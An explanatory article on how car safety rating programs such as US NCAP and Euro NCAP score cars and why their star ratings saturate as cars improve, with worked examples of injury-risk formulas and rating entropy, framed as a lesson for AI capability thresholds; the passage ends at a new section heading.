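# How car safety ratings stay meaningful as cars improve, and what this teaches about AI capability thresholds

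## What new car assessment programs do

A new car assessment program (NCAP) tests new cars beyond what the law requires and publishes the results for buyers, usually as a rating of up to five stars. The United States government set up the first one in 1978, and Europe, Australia, Japan and other regions followed. Carmakers have since become very good at these tests, and when nearly every car earns top marks, the ratings no longer help buyers choose. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence face a related problem with capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards or legal duties.

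### The legal minimum and the consumer rating

Every new car must meet a legal minimum for safety before it goes on sale. In the US, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set that minimum, covering everything from windshield wipers to how the body holds up in a crash. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, then tests a limited number to check. A carmaker whose model fails such a check risks civil penalties, an expensive recall and lawsuits, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In Europe, an authority must approve each model before sale, a procedure called type approval. Both systems are pass/fail, so they don't help a buyer choose between two cars in a showroom that have both passed.

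Consumer safety ratings assess cars beyond what the law requires. They have no pass mark, and a dealer may sell a one-star car as freely as a five-star one. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, a car that only meets Europe's approval requirements gets no stars. In 2025, carmakers asked NHTSA for more time to prepare for a batch of new tests, and the agency gave them a year. But NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) describes the program as "a consumer information program, not a compliance program", so the agency saw no need to make sure that the vast majority of vehicles would pass a new test from the start. A rating test that most cars fail can still help buyers find the few that pass, whereas a legal standard that most cars failed would leave dealers with little to sell.

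Rating tests are still closely tied to legal tests. In the legal frontal crash test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour. For its ratings, NHTSA ran the same test at 35. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the faster crash releases about 36 percent more energy ((35/30)² ≈ 1.36), which exposes differences between cars that all pass at 30.

That margin can also disappear if the legal test gets harder and the rating test doesn't. A rating may then show little more than that a car meets the legal standard. When GAO reviewed the program in 2005, NHTSA was raising the speed of the legal frontal test to 35 miles per hour, the same as the rating test.

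### How the programs began

Congress ordered the American program in the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act of 1972, which called for a measure of how well different cars protect their occupants in a crash. NHTSA established the program in 1978 and dates its first frontal crash tests to 1979, though GAO says they began in 1978 with model year 1979 cars. The agency added side crash tests in the 1990s and a rating for rollover risk soon after 2000.

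NHTSA first published numerical scores for the likelihood of injury to the head, chest and upper legs. In appropriations reports for fiscal year 1992, Congress asked the agency to find a clearer way to inform buyers. NHTSA tested several formats on focus groups in 1993. The groups preferred a five-star scale, which NHTSA introduced with model year 1994 and programs abroad later copied.

A 1996 National Academy of Sciences study, which GAO cites, warned that stars are inherently positive symbols and that the public may not understand how much one level differs from the next. A consumer group made the same complaint, pointing out that a three-star hotel is perfectly acceptable. If buyers read three stars on a car the same way, the scale has a narrower useful range even before cars improve.

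Europe started later and with weaker testing requirements. In the mid-1990s European law required only one full-scale crash test, a block impact meant to limit how far the steering column moved into the cabin. By then, government researchers had developed better procedures. The UK Department for Transport built Euro NCAP around them, and in November 1996 the Swedish road administration, the international motoring federation FIA and a consumer testing group joined. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) recounts this history and was written by people who work for Euro NCAP, its member bodies and its test laboratories.

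The first results, for seven small cars, came out in February 1997, when the highest possible rating was four stars. According to the AA, a British motoring club, the Ford Fiesta did best with three stars, and the Rover 100 got one. The Volvo S40 earned four stars that July, after carmakers had attacked the tests and the rating system and claimed that no car could ever do so.

The critics had probably misjudged what existing designs could already do, since five months is very little time to engineer a car. Van Ratingen and colleagues instead take the episode as proof that manufacturers can make great improvements quickly once they have a clear target. Either way, carmakers' forecasts of what their cars could never achieve were a poor guide to where to set the top of the scale. Euro NCAP made a fifth star possible by adding an optional test in which the car slides sideways into a pole, and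 the Renault Laguna earned it in June 2001.

### Who runs the tests, and who pays

US NCAP is a government program with a small public budget. In fiscal year 2004, its $7.7 million budget paid for 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests. NHTSA generally publishes a proposal and takes comments before changing the program.

Euro NCAP, based in Leuven, has been an international association under Belgian law since 1998. Van Ratingen and colleagues counted twelve members in 2016, none of them carmakers: six national governments, the regional government of Catalonia, the FIA, the German and Italian motoring clubs, Consumers International, and Thatcham, a British research center that works for insurers. The member governments also help make European vehicle law, but the ratings are separate from it. Euro NCAP argues that the ratings bring safety equipment to market faster than regulation alone would.

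ANCAP, the program for Australia and New Zealand, has similar backing from governments and motoring clubs in both countries. It shares its test protocols with Euro NCAP. A protocol is the published document that sets out how testers run and score a test.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is unusual among these programs. It is a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, and it competes with the government program for the same buyers' attention. It grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, which it considers clearer to the public than stars, and it also gives yearly awards. To win its Top Safety Pick in 2026, a car needs a good grade in each of three crash tests and at least an acceptable grade for its headlights and for avoiding pedestrians, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

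None of these bodies can test every model, so they have to choose. NHTSA picks models that it expects to sell well, or that have a new structure or better safety equipment. It buys the basic version from dealers, as a customer would, and has contractors crash-test it. NHTSA chose 37 vehicles for model year 2025. A rating carries over from year to year while a model stays essentially the same, so those 37 and the earlier results together covered about 87 percent of the new fleet. For driver assistance technology, the agency relies on manufacturers to report which of their systems pass. It checked five models itself in 2025 and listed ten for 2026.

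Euro NCAP reaches about the same coverage, around 90 percent of new cars sold, in a different way. Each member sponsors at least one test a year, and carmakers often nominate their own models, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Whoever nominates a car pays for the full assessment, which uses at least six cars, destroys four of them and costs several hundred thousand euros.

A carmaker paying for the examination of its own car is an obvious conflict of interest. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, contains a good deal of machinery against it:

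- Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the test cars, and selects them at random from normal production.
- The basic rating counts only safety equipment that comes as standard on the whole model range.
- If inspectors suspect a prototype part, Euro NCAP repeats the test and restricts how it selects that manufacturer's next two models.
- Staying away does not protect a weak car, since a member can nominate any model on sale that has no valid rating.

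One soft spot remains. The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory, although no brand may go to the same one more than three times running.

### Why carmakers want stars that no law requires

The most obvious reason is that buyers see the ratings. American ratings appear on the window sticker of every rated new car, and manufacturers routinely use them in advertising, as NHTSA notes. Magazines and consumer guides include the results in their own scores, which reach many more people than the agency could. Company fleets also matter because they buy in bulk and are responsible for their drivers' safety. Euro NCAP tells them to buy five-star cars with a recent rating.

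Ratings can hurt or help a manufacturer. The Rover 100 left the market within months of receiving a single star. It was an aging design with roots in 1980, so the rating may only have hastened its end, but other manufacturers could hardly have missed the timing. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since its beginnings, says in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that competition over five-star ratings took off after Renault's success with the Laguna.

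In 2011, the US regulator NHTSA began recommending cars whose forward collision warning met its criteria, marking them with a checkmark on its website. About 6 percent of vehicles qualified at the start, and 92 percent did by 2023. The agency credits its recommendation for the increase, but sensors also got cheaper over those twelve years and rival programs promoted the same technology, so the recommendation can't explain the whole rise.

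This incentive ends at five stars. A carmaker can raise a four-star model's rating by making it safer, but further safety improvements to a five-star model don't change its rating.

### Saturation and rating inflation

*Rating inflation* is a rise in average grades over time under an unchanged standard, whatever the cause. *Saturation* occurs when most tested products get one of the top one or two grades, so the grade no longer distinguishes between them.

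Suppose a program measures only the chance that a crash of fixed severity seriously injures the driver. It awards five stars for a risk below 10 percent, four for 10 to just under 20, three for 20 to just under 30, two for 30 to just under 40, and one for 40 or more. It tests five cars and never changes the scale. Every few years, each maker replaces its model with one that has half the risk.

| Car | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
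|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% (5 stars) | 4% (5 stars) | 2% (5 stars) |
| B | 16% (4 stars) | 8% (5 stars) | 4% (5 stars) |
| C | 24% (3 stars) | 12% (4 stars) | 6% (5 stars) |
| D | 32% (2 stars) | 16% (4 stars) | 8% (5 stars) |
| E | 48% (1 star) | 24% (3 stars) | 12% (4 stars) |
| Average | 3.0 stars | 4.2 stars | 4.8 stars |

The rise in the bottom row is rating inflation. The ratings are already saturating by the second generation, when four of the five cars have four or five stars, and they are fully saturated by the third. The cars' relative risks stay the same throughout. Car D is still four times as dangerous as car A in this crash, but a buyer who looks only at the stars cannot tell them apart.

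Some convergence in the stars is reasonable, because the gap between A and D has shrunk from 24 percentage points to 6 and everyone is safer. If the remaining gap were too small for buyers to care about, the program could leave its scale alone. But six extra serious injuries in every hundred such crashes is not that small, and the maker of car D can no longer gain a star by closing the gap.

Saturation and inflation can also occur separately. A test that is too easy from the start is saturated without any inflation. When the average rating rises gradually from one and a half stars to three, ratings have inflated, but there is still plenty of room for higher scores.

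The words "whatever its cause" matter too, because grades can rise when makers learn the test as well as when cars get safer, as they do in the invented case. An average star rating alone can't show which happened. Van Ratingen and colleagues give an example from the frontal crash test. The dummy's knees always strike the same small patches of the dashboard, and manufacturers generally kept those patches free of hazards. Real people's knees can hit almost anywhere within reach, and the untested areas often hid dangerous structures. Euro NCAP now examines the whole area and deducts points for hazards.

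Both big programs ran into saturation in the 2000s. GAO warned in 2005 that US ratings had risen so far that buyers could see few differences among new cars and carmakers had little incentive to make them safer. By 2007, according to van Ratingen and colleagues, so many cars had five stars for adult protection that the press was losing interest in Euro NCAP's results, and the high adult ratings kept buyers from seeing how much less carmakers had done for pedestrians.

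## How test results become stars

Both big programs rebuilt their ratings soon after the ratings saturated. Euro NCAP introduced a new scheme in 2009 and replaced it in 2026. NHTSA still calculates the American stars with a formula from its 2008 decision notice, *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). The agency planned to start using the formula in model year 2010, but postponed the start to model year 2011 in a second notice that December, *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2008).

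In both programs, sensors in the dummies take readings during a crash test. NHTSA converts those readings into an estimated probability of injury and compares it with a fixed average. Euro NCAP converts them into points, adds points for many things that don't involve dummies, and requires a minimum score in every area.

### From sensor readings to a risk of injury

NHTSA combines six results for each car. Two come from a 35-mile-per-hour frontal crash, with one dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and another the size of a small woman beside it. Two more come from a side crash, in which a moving barrier hits the car at 38.5 miles per hour, with the larger dummy in the driver's seat and the smaller one in the back. The fifth comes from a test in which the car slides sideways into a pole at 20 miles per hour with the smaller dummy in the driver's seat. The sixth is an estimate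 of how easily the car rolls over.

Each reading goes into an *injury risk curve*, a formula that gives the probability of an injury of a certain severity for any value of the reading. Researchers fit these curves to experiments, many of them on human cadavers, though the neck data came from paired tests on pigs and dummies. For the driver in the frontal crash, NHTSA uses four curves:

- Head: p = Φ((ln HIC − 7.45231) / 0.73998), where HIC, the head injury criterion, summarizes how violently the head decelerates over at most 15 milliseconds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
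- Neck: p = 1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969·N)), where N combines the pull or push along the neck with the force bending it. If tension or compression alone implies a higher risk, NHTSA takes that instead.
- Chest: p = 1 / (1 + e^(12.597 − 0.05861·35 − 1.568·D^0.4612)), where D is how far the chest compresses, in millimeters.
- Thigh: p = 1 / (1 + e^(5.7949 − 0.5196·F)), where F is the force along the thigh bone, in kilonewtons.

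The head, neck and chest curves give the risk of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The thigh curve starts at level 2 because it mostly reflects shattered kneecaps, which often disable people for a long time.

NHTSA then works out the chance that the driver suffers at least one of these injuries. The chance of escaping an injury with probability p is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping all of them is the product of those terms. The joint probability of injury is therefore 1 − Π(1 − p). Here is the calculation for an invented car:

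| Driver, frontal crash | Reading | Risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Head | HIC of 250 | 0.5% |
| Neck | N of 0.30 | 6.7% |
| Chest | 22 mm | 1.8% |
| Thigh | 2.0 kN | 0.9% |
| At least one injury | 1 − (0.9955 × 0.9332 × 0.9824 × 0.9915) | 9.5% |

Any car would get more than half of the neck's 6.7 percent risk, because the curve gives 1 / (1 + e^3.227), or 3.8 percent, even with no load on the neck. If every sensor in the dummy read zero, the calculated joint risk would still be about 4 percent, or one driver injured in every 25.

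The 35 in the chest formula is an age, roughly that of the average driver. With 65 instead, the same 22 millimeters of compression carries a 9.4 percent risk rather than 1.8 percent. The joint risk rises to 16.6 percent, which lowers the driver's seat from five stars to three on the cut-offs below.

Multiplying the terms is also valid only if the injuries are independent, as NHTSA assumes. In real crashes, a hard impact probably loads the head and chest together, so the same people tend to suffer several injuries, and the true chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. That should matter little for ranking cars, but it is a reason not to take 9.5 percent literally.

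General Motors had suggested the simpler method of weighting each reading by how common that type of injury is and adding the results. Ford objected that injury risk doesn't rise in a straight line with the readings. NHTSA agreed and added that a weighted sum would not represent the risk of any injury, so nobody could use it to say how much more dangerous one car was than another.

### From risk to stars

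Next, NHTSA divides each risk by a baseline of 15 percent. A relative risk of 0.80 means that an occupant is 20 percent less likely to suffer an injury than in the baseline car. The cut-offs are as follows:

| Stars | Relative risk (front, side and overall) | Injury risk (front and side) | Risk of rolling over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.67 | below 10% | below 10% |
| 4 | 0.67 to below 1.00 | 10% to below 15% | 10% to below 20% |
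| 3 | 1.00 to below 1.33 | 15% to below 20% | 20% to below 30% |
| 2 | 1.33 to below 2.67 | 20% to below 40% | 30% to below 40% |
| 1 | 2.67 or more | 40% or more | 40% or more |

The 15 percent comes from the frontal crash, where it was the average risk for drivers of model year 2008 cars. NHTSA put that average on the border between three and four stars and reserved the fifth star for roughly the best 15 percent of cars. On this scale, the average model year 1995 car, with a risk of 30 percent, would have earned two stars. A car that met the legal limits with a 20 percent margin would have a risk of 52.1 percent and get one star.

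The baseline has weaker support in the other tests. NHTSA had no comparable frontal results for the small female dummy and assumed they would be similar to the male dummy's. For side crashes, it had results for six cars, which the barrier had hit at 33 miles per hour instead of 38.5. Their average risk was 16 percent. For rollover, the agency simply chose 15 percent to match.

We need five more results for the invented car. Suppose the front passenger's risk is 12.2 percent, and the side barrier test gives 5 percent for the driver and 8 percent for the passenger behind the driver. For the pole test, we can use results from a real car, a 2006 Volkswagen Passat. Its dummy recorded a head injury criterion of 323, calculated here over up to 36 milliseconds, and a force of 3,778 newtons on the pelvis. The head curve gives a risk of 1.2 percent. The pelvis curve for this dummy, 1 / (1 + e^(6.3055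 − 0.00094·F)) with F in newtons, gives 6.0 percent, so the joint risk is 7.1 percent.

The rollover estimate depends mainly on the static stability factor (SSF), which is half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the car's center of gravity. If the car doesn't tip up in a sharp steering test, its estimated risk of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash is 1 / (1 + e^(2.8891 + 1.1686·ln(SSF − 0.9))). An SSF of 1.35, typical in 2008, gives a risk of 12.4 percent.

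| Result | Risk | Relative risk | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, driver | 9.5% | 0.63 | 5 |
| Frontal, passenger | 12.2% | 0.81 | 4 |
| Side barrier, driver | 5.0% | 0.33 | 5 |
| Side barrier, rear passenger | 8.0% | 0.53 | 5 |
| Side pole, driver | 7.1% | 0.47 | 5 |
| Rollover | 12.4% | 0.83 | 4 |

NHTSA averages the two frontal risks to get 10.9 percent, which is a relative risk of 0.73 and earns four stars. To get the driver's risk in side crashes, it weights the barrier test at 80 percent and the pole test at 20 percent, in line with the share of belted drivers' deaths in each kind of crash. The result is 5.4 percent. Averaging this with the rear passenger's 8 percent gives 6.7 percent, which is a relative risk of 0.45 and earns five stars.

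The overall score weights frontal, side and rollover results at 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, their shares of injuries to belted occupants:

(5 × 0.73 + 4 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.83) / 12 = 0.66

The limit for five stars is 0.67, so the car gets five stars overall, even though it earned only four each for frontal crashes and rollover. If a slightly higher center of gravity reduced its stability factor to 1.30, its score would be 0.69 and it would get four stars. The rounding rule can also matter near a cut-off. *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2014) corrected an earlier NHTSA notice that named a different rounding method from the one the agency used.

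A car can also do very badly in one test and still get a good average. NHTSA ran the same pole test on a 2007 Honda Pilot, a model with the top overall grade in IIHS's side crash test. The dummy's readings were 3,464 for the head and 6,649 newtons for the pelvis, which work out to a 91 percent risk of injury. If the invented car had those readings in place of the Passat's, its pole result would drop to one star and its side rating to three. Its overall score would be 0.85, which still earns four stars.

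Several groups warned NHTSA about this kind of masking, so the agency published the separate results next to the overall one. General Motors wanted seats weighted by how often people sit in them, but the agency declined. That weighting would have made the back seat count for very little and given manufacturers less reason to fit good protection there.

The frontal crash test doesn't capture the advantage a heavy car has over a light one, because hitting a rigid barrier is like hitting a car of the same weight. NHTSA therefore tells buyers to compare frontal and overall ratings only between cars within 250 pounds of each other. Buyers can compare side ratings between cars of any weight, because every car is tested with the same barrier and the same pole.

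### How Euro NCAP awards points

Euro NCAP sets two limits for each reading instead of using a joint probability. A car gets full points at the stricter limit or better, none at the looser limit or worse, and partial points in between. The looser limits originally came from European legislation, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a paper by Euro NCAP's technical staff and partners (Ellway, Sandner and colleagues). Those limits guaranteed only basic protection, so Euro NCAP added the stricter ones to distinguish good cars from adequate ones.

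Injury research still informs the limits. For the average-size male dummy, a car originally earned full points for chest compression of up to 22 millimeters, a 5 percent risk of serious injury, and no points at 50 millimeters, a 50 percent risk. In 2015 Euro NCAP lowered the limit for no points to 42 millimeters, a 25 percent risk, and in 2026 it lowered the limit for full points to 20. If points fall in a straight line between the limits, a car that compresses the chest by 32 millimeters would have earned 64 percent of the points before 2015 and 50 percent from then until 2026, and would earn 45 percent now, although it protects the chest just as well.

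Repeated crash tests of the same model never give identical readings, which leads to disputes when a result falls near a limit. Since 2026, manufacturers may predict their cars' readings before the full-scale tests. Euro NCAP sorts readings into colored bands from good to poor. If the measured value is within a quarter of a band's width of the prediction, the prediction counts; otherwise, the measured value counts. Ellway and colleagues say this avoids such disputes. It also seems to let a manufacturer that knows its car well predict slightly better readings than it expects.

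From 2009 to 2025 Euro NCAP rated cars in four areas: protection of adults, protection of children, protection of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and safety assistance technology. It turned the points in each area into a percentage. The Nissan Leaf's 35.4 points for adult protection, for example, became 93 percent in Euro NCAP's data sheet (2018). Each star level required a minimum percentage in every area, and by the end of the scheme a five-star car needed 80 percent for adult protection, according to Business Motoring's *Skoda Elroq receives five-star Euro NCAP rating*.

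### The 2026 scheme

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) replaces those areas with four stages that follow the course of a crash, from ordinary driving to rescue. Each stage is worth 100 points:

| Stage | What earns the points |
|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Monitoring of seat belts and occupants (30), keeping the driver engaged (30), speed and steering assistance (40) |
| Crash Avoidance | Avoiding frontal collisions (60), lane departures (20) and low-speed collisions (20) |
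| Crash Protection | Frontal impact (40), side impact (35), rear impact (5), impact with pedestrians and cyclists (20) |
| Post-Crash Safety | Information for rescuers (40), automatic emergency calls and braking after a crash (25), getting people out (35) |

Euro NCAP now groups all the crash tests with dummies into one of its four stages. The old adult score used the worse of the driver's and passenger's results for each part of the body. Euro NCAP now scores every seat separately, because dummies of different sizes occupy the same seat in different tests.

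A car's stars depend on its weakest stage, which Euro NCAP calls the worst-score principle. For each star level there is a minimum score in each stage, the *balance threshold*. In 2026 these are:

| Stars | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
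| 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Euro NCAP gives manufacturers a "soft landing" by setting lower limits for the first two stages now and raising them later. It rounds every stage score down, so 79.879 counts as 79 and falls short of a limit of 80.

A car could still reach 80 points for Crash Protection with one dangerous flaw. For such cases Euro NCAP has extra conditions that it calls backstops:

- A car that meets every five-star threshold gets only four stars if any critical body region is red, the color for a score of zero. In frontal crashes these regions are the head, neck, chest and abdomen. In side crashes they also include the driver's pelvis.
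- A car needs at least 10 of the 20 points for impacts with pedestrians and cyclists before it can earn points for automatically avoiding frontal collisions with them. Good brakes therefore can't make up for a dangerous front end.
- If the car offers assisted driving, even as an option, it gets no points for keeping the driver engaged unless the system scores at least half marks for monitoring the driver and for sharing control.
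- If the driver assistance is unbearable on the road, for example because of constant false alarms, Euro NCAP can withhold the rating altogether.

The rule on red regions doesn't cover results from computer simulations or, in frontal crashes, the legs. The Geely E2 lost many points for poor protection of the driver's legs in an offset frontal crash, according to Euro NCAP (2026), but still scored 86 for Crash Protection and received five stars.

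Under the compensation rule, a car that falls short of a higher star level may use up to 5 surplus points from one stage to fill a gap in an adjacent one. The rule applies only to the first three stages, so Crash Avoidance can exchange points with Safe Driving or Crash Protection, but those two cannot exchange points with each other. A car can use each surplus point only once.

Under a strict worst-score rule, a car could lose a star by falling one point short in one test, and Euro NCAP introduced compensation mainly to make the rating less sensitive to such small shortfalls. It also argues that technology in neighboring stages partly addresses the same crashes. That is plausible for automatic braking and a soft hood, since the hood can reduce a pedestrian's injuries if the car doesn't brake in time. It is harder to see how a better seat-belt reminder makes up for failing to respond to a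 motorcyclist at a junction, though the 5-point limit keeps any such exchange small.

### Two cars near the limits

Euro NCAP published results for the new Nissan Leaf in November 2026 and for the Cupra Raval, a small electric car, in September. Both cars earned four stars, and the Raval's rating applies to the car with standard equipment. The table shows how far each car was from the thresholds that matter for its rating.

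| | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Leaf, score | 59 | 58 | 78 | 85 |
| Leaf against four-star minimum | +9 | −2 | +8 | +15 |
| Cupra Raval, score | 58 | 66 | 91 | 95 |
| Raval against five-star minimum | −2 | −4 | +11 | +15 |

The Leaf's scores come from a results table in Hesse (2026), *Euro NCAP 2026*. The car scored 58 points for Crash Avoidance, 2 below the four-star minimum, so without compensation it would get three stars. Each neighboring stage has more than the 2 surplus points needed to make up the difference. Such compensation appears to be the only way to reconcile the published scores with the fourth star.

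Halas (2026), in *Testy Euro NCAP*, blames the Leaf's lost fifth star on two features that are not standard. The lack of front corner radars weakened its emergency braking for crossing traffic, and the center airbag, which keeps front occupants from hitting each other, costs extra. The radars seem to have mattered far more, because the Leaf was 2 points short of five stars in Crash Protection, where the airbag counts, and 12 short in Crash Avoidance, too many for any compensation to cover.

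The Raval was much closer to a fifth star. It needed 2 more points for Safe Driving and 4 for Crash Avoidance, and it had 11 to spare in Crash Protection. Four of those could have lifted Crash Avoidance to 70. But Crash Protection isn't adjacent to Safe Driving, and Crash Avoidance, being short itself, had nothing to pass on. Safe Driving therefore stayed at 58 and the car at four stars. (With an optional pack of extra safety technology, the Raval gets five.)

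The Kia Seltos, with 67, 71, 84 and 90 points, received five stars in the same round as the Leaf. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average of the four stages, at 20, 20, 50 and 10 percent, but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year. On that average, the four-star standard Raval would get 79.8 and the five-star Seltos 78.6, because the Raval is better in a crash. The American approach, which averages results, would have counted that strength. Euro NCAP gives up some accuracy about overall safety so that manufacturers can't neglect a whole stage.

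### What happens to each scale as cars improve

NHTSA set its baseline once and reuses it so that buyers can compare cars across model years. For a driver in a frontal crash, five stars mean an estimated risk below 10 percent in both a 2012 car and a 2026 car. The drawback is that ratings saturate as cars improve, because the top band is not subdivided. NHTSA's website still describes five stars as a risk "much less than average", but the average it uses dates from 2008, so nearly every new car can be better than that average if the whole fleet improves.

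The baseline would be easy to change arithmetically, and the 2008 notice allows this after public comment. If NHTSA halved the baseline to 7.5 percent and kept the same relative cut-offs, the invented car's overall score would go from 0.66 to 1.31, and its rating would drop from five stars to three. Cars would again have room to improve before reaching the top band, but five stars would no longer mean the same thing as before the change. Specialists could still convert between the two scales, because the underlying risks would remain comparable and the agency publishes a ratings calculator with the dummies' readings each year.

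Euro NCAP can make its stars harder to earn by moving the limits for a reading, redistributing points, raising a threshold or replacing a test. It also publishes percentage scores, which show differences among five-star cars. In November 2025, when many cars had the top rating, Euro NCAP (2025) pointed buyers to these scores. But each percentage is a share of the points available that year, and there is no fixed quantity, like NHTSA's injury risk, for converting old scores into new ones. The previous generation of the Nissan Leaf earned five stars in 2018 with scores of 93, 86, 71 and 71 percent, as reported in CarAdvice's *Nissan Leaf scores five stars in Euro NCAP testing*. Its successor has four stars, with scores of 59, 58, 78 and 85 percent in a different set of four categories. A buyer choosing between a used Leaf and a new one can't tell from these numbers which would protect them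 better in the same crash.

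## How many cars earn top scores, and why

NHTSA and Euro NCAP both give four or five stars to nearly every car they test. NHTSA's scale is fixed, so high scores should become more common as cars improve, but Euro NCAP keeps raising its requirements, which should keep its top grade scarce.

### Star counts in the United States

According to NHTSA's 2008 decision notice, fewer than 30 percent of model year 1979 vehicles would have received four or five stars for the driver in the frontal crash test, had star ratings existed then. For model year 2007, the share was 98 percent. The newer side and rollover ratings were approaching the same level much faster.

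GAO looked at the ratings shortly before they reached that point. In 2004, the average ranged from 4.3 stars for the rear passenger in a side crash to 4.6 for the driver in a frontal crash. NHTSA ran 49 frontal and 18 side crash tests that year, and over 95 percent of them produced four or five stars. GAO also counted models with ratings carried over from earlier years and "corporate twins", nearly identical vehicles with different brand names, which brought the total to 234 rated vehicles. This larger group scored slightly lower than the newly tested cars.

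The overhaul for model year 2011 made five stars rare at first. Wiesenfelder's *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010) covers the first 33 results, in which two vehicles had five stars overall, 28 had four, two had three and one had two. Five stars had dominated the frontal and side ratings the year before. No frontal or side rating rose under the new system, and the Toyota Camry fell from all fives to three stars in both.

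But 30 of those 33 vehicles, or 91 percent, still had four or five stars. The overhaul had moved most cars down one grade without spreading them out. The sample also covered fewer than 33 models, since it included four versions of the Audi A4 and four of the Cadillac Escalade. NHTSA expected to publish at most 55 results for that model year, in a market with more than 300 models.

Carmakers soon recovered the lost stars. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2015), a proposal for the next overhaul, reports that many new vehicles reached four and five stars "very quickly", even in the new tests with new dummies. The agency described the share only as "a high percentage". In comments to the agency, Consumer Reports (2022) wrote that almost all vehicles were getting four or five stars.

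The nonprofit news organization FairWarning reported in *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish in the breakdown lane* (2019) that 98 percent of all vehicles tested that year received four or five stars for crashworthiness. The article gives no source for the number, which matches the one in NHTSA's 2008 notice. That older figure covers only driver ratings in frontal crashes for model year 2007, on a scale that NHTSA has since replaced. FairWarning may have repeated it or had a new count that happened to match. The other descriptions make a share in the nineties believable, but 98 percent is not a reliable figure for the current American scale.

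### Star counts in Europe

None of the first seven cars Euro NCAP rated got more than three stars. Five-star ratings were common by 2007, and the new rating scheme of 2009 didn't make them scarce for long. Around 75 percent of the 55 cars tested in 2019 got five stars, according to Euro NCAP's *The Year in Numbers* (2020).

Euro NCAP tightened its requirements again in 2023 and then did not change them until 2026. According to its *InReview 2025* (2026), 82 percent of cars earned five stars in 2023, 68 percent in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025. Of the 108 cars tested in 2025, 106 earned at least four stars, which is the 98 percent that Euro NCAP advertises. None of the 166 cars tested over the three years earned fewer than three stars.

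### How much the stars still tell a buyer

Information theory offers a way to measure what a saturated scale has lost. The *entropy* of a set of grades is the average amount that someone learns from being told a car's grade. If p is the share of cars in each grade, then

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

and the result is in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If every car has five stars, the entropy is zero, because a buyer knows the grade before looking it up. If all five grades are equally common, it is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

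In a batch of results from November 2025, 18 of 23 cars earned five stars, according to Euro NCAP. Counting the other five as four-star cars, the shares are 0.783 and 0.217:

H = 0.783 × 0.354 + 0.217 × 2.202 = 0.76 bits

The star ratings in that batch gave about a third as much information as five equally common grades would. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups, along with the chance that two cars picked at random have the same number of stars.

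| Cars | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star | Entropy (bits) | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally common grades | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.32 | 20% |
| US, first 33 of model year 2011 | 2 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 72% |
| Euro NCAP, 2023 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 69% |
| Euro NCAP, 2024 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 51% |
| Euro NCAP, 2025 | 76 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 57% |
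| Euro NCAP, November 2025 batch | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 64% |

Only 6 percent of the first 33 vehicles rated under the American overhaul had five stars, yet by this measure their ratings carried less information than Euro NCAP's did in 2025, when 70 percent of cars had five. A buyer learns little from a grade that almost every car gets, even if that grade is four stars rather than five.

We can also calculate an upper limit on the entropy when we know only the combined share of cars with four and five stars. If that share is 98 percent, the entropy is at most 1.15 bits, and it reaches that limit only when four and five stars are equally common.

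These are averages, and a rare grade gives a buyer far more information than a common one. In 2025, learning that a car had five stars gave a buyer log₂(108/76), or 0.5 bits. Learning that it had three gave 5.8 bits, because only two cars did that badly. A saturated rating can therefore still help buyers avoid the worst cars, even when it is nearly useless for choosing among the rest.

More seriously, entropy doesn't measure whether the grades are right. Stars assigned at random, in equal numbers, would carry the full 2.32 bits but give no information about safety. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the cars are. In the November batch, the BMW 2 Series Gran Coupé got four stars because it scored 78 percent for adult protection. The Lucid Gravity got five stars with 83 percent, and the Leapmotor B10 got five with 93 percent. The two five-star cars were 10 points apart on adult protection,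 twice the gap between the Lucid and the BMW.

### Why so many cars score so well

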